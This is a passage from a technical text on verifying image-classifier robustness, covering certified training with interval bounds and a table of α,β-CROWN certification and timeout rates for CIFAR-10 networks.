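Developers can also reduce the loss of precision by changing the network. Shi and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks on attacked images. Without such training, tiny changes to an image can alter the label, so few useful properties are true. Training on attacked images makes more properties true but doesn't directly make them easier to prove. *Certified training* goes further by including the verifier's bounds in the training loss. These bounds usually come from interval arithmetic, which takes little computation. Wide intervals increase the training loss, so training favours weights that keep them narrow.

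Narrow intervals should suit smooth activations well. On one side of zero, the upper bound on the gap between a sigmoid and its chord shrinks with the square of the interval's width, so halving every width cuts the bound to a quarter, while the gap for an unstable ReLU only halves. The experimental evidence on smooth networks is weaker than this argument. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a fully connected sigmoid network with six layers of 500 neurons had a certified radius of 0.078, about eight times that of a much smaller network with three layers of 200. Better bounding lines have never produced a gain of that size, so the most likely explanation is that the networks were trained differently. One of the two competition transformers also had an interval term in its loss, but the two differ in depth and patch size as well, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of that term.

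The best measurements come from ReLU networks. Konstantin Kaulen used certified training on six convolutional image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues give the results for the four CIFAR-10 networks:

| Radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
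| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The share of undecided properties is well below the 23 per cent for the MNIST sigmoid and tanh networks, although the data, radii and time limits all differ. Training for the larger radius left almost no properties undecided, but accuracy fell by more than 26 percentage points. Across all six networks, 2,994 properties timed out, taking almost 35 days of computation in total.

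Even a small share of undecided properties can change which network a developer should choose. At 2/255, 66.0 per cent of images are certified for the standard network and 60.3 per cent for the wide one, so the standard network appears more robust. If every property that timed out were true, the figures would be 72.6 and 74.6 per cent, and the wide network would be both more accurate and more robust.
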